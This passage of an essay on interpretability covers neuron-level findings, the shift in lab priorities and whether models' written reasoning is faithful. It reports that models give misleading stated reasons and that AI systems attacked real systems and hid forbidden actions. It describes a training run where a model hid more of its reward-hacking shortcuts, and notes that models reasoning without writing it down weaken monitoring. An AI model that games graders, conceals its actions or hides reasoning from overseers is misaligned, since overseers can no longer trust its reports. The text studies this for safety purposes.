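Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by examining what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the Bible. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

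This finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could respond to several unrelated things on different occasions and still pass. It may be more useful for explaining a single output. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Facts are still distributed, as spelling rules were in NETtalk, but the neurons involved generally represent things related to the fact. The older view was therefore partly right about how knowledge is spread, but probably too pessimistic about whether people could interpret individual neurons.

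### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

The number of pieces is a separate obstacle. Tigges and colleagues had reported that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of a model's activations in one set of its neurons raised its average error by only 2.9 per cent, which suggested that few neurons matter at any moment. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the results for the smallest and largest models were:

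| | Smallest (270 million weights) | Largest (27 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons needed for each token | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Number of neurons needed for each token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 |

As the models grew, the share of neurons involved fell, but their number rose twentyfold. Even with a perfect one-line description of each of these neurons, an account of a single token from the largest model would take 286,000 lines. The 10,000 rules needed for Thrun's robot arm were already too many for anyone to use.

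The comparison is somewhat unfair, because these neurons maintain the model's predictions in general, and a particular conclusion may depend on far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as the patterns from sparse autoencoders, and built a method for tracing the neurons behind one output. Researchers still have to decide which neurons they can leave out. An average error may also hide the rare case in which a weak activation matters, just as average fidelity hid the failures of extracted rules. All these results come from open models, and testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret.

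Readable neurons already have some practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than a keyword search but worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model through further training, which is close to what the critics wanted from an analysis.

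The Anthropic team that had tried hardest to explain whole networks has nevertheless changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms but now favours work that could improve safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. A full understanding had proved difficult. Meanwhile, AI systems, including Anthropic's own, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators urgently needed to know what had led to each decision. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe it as a turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular problems. Sceptics had been pressing for something like this. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest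 for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that more than a decade of work on mechanisms may never prove useful in practice.

The tools Lindsey considers promising include some that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, though the team says they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These translations are also post hoc explanations, so although they are far easier to read than a list of weights, somebody still has to check that they match the activity they describe.

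### Models that write down their own reasons

A language model can also explain its own answers. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and a doctor could read it more easily than anything MYCIN printed. But MYCIN's explanations came from its record of the rules it had used, while a language model's stated reasons are more output from the same network. The way the model produces them doesn't guarantee that they match the computation behind its answer. In that respect, they are closer to the canned text that Swartout warned about.

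In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning of two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, revealed what had led to their answers. They showed each model some multiple-choice questions with worked answers, in which the correct choice was always A, and then asked a new question. The models then chose A more often. In another version, the person asking suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models gave other grounds for the wrong answers. Of 426 explanations the researchers read, one mentioned what had influenced the model. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, researchers added hints about the answer to questions for newer models that had been built to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent.

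Training can make the mismatch worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good grade without properly doing the task. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, according to the model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

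If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would have become 126, and the number left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less often. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

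Leaving the reasoning alone preserves some of its value as evidence, but can't reveal steps the model never writes down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
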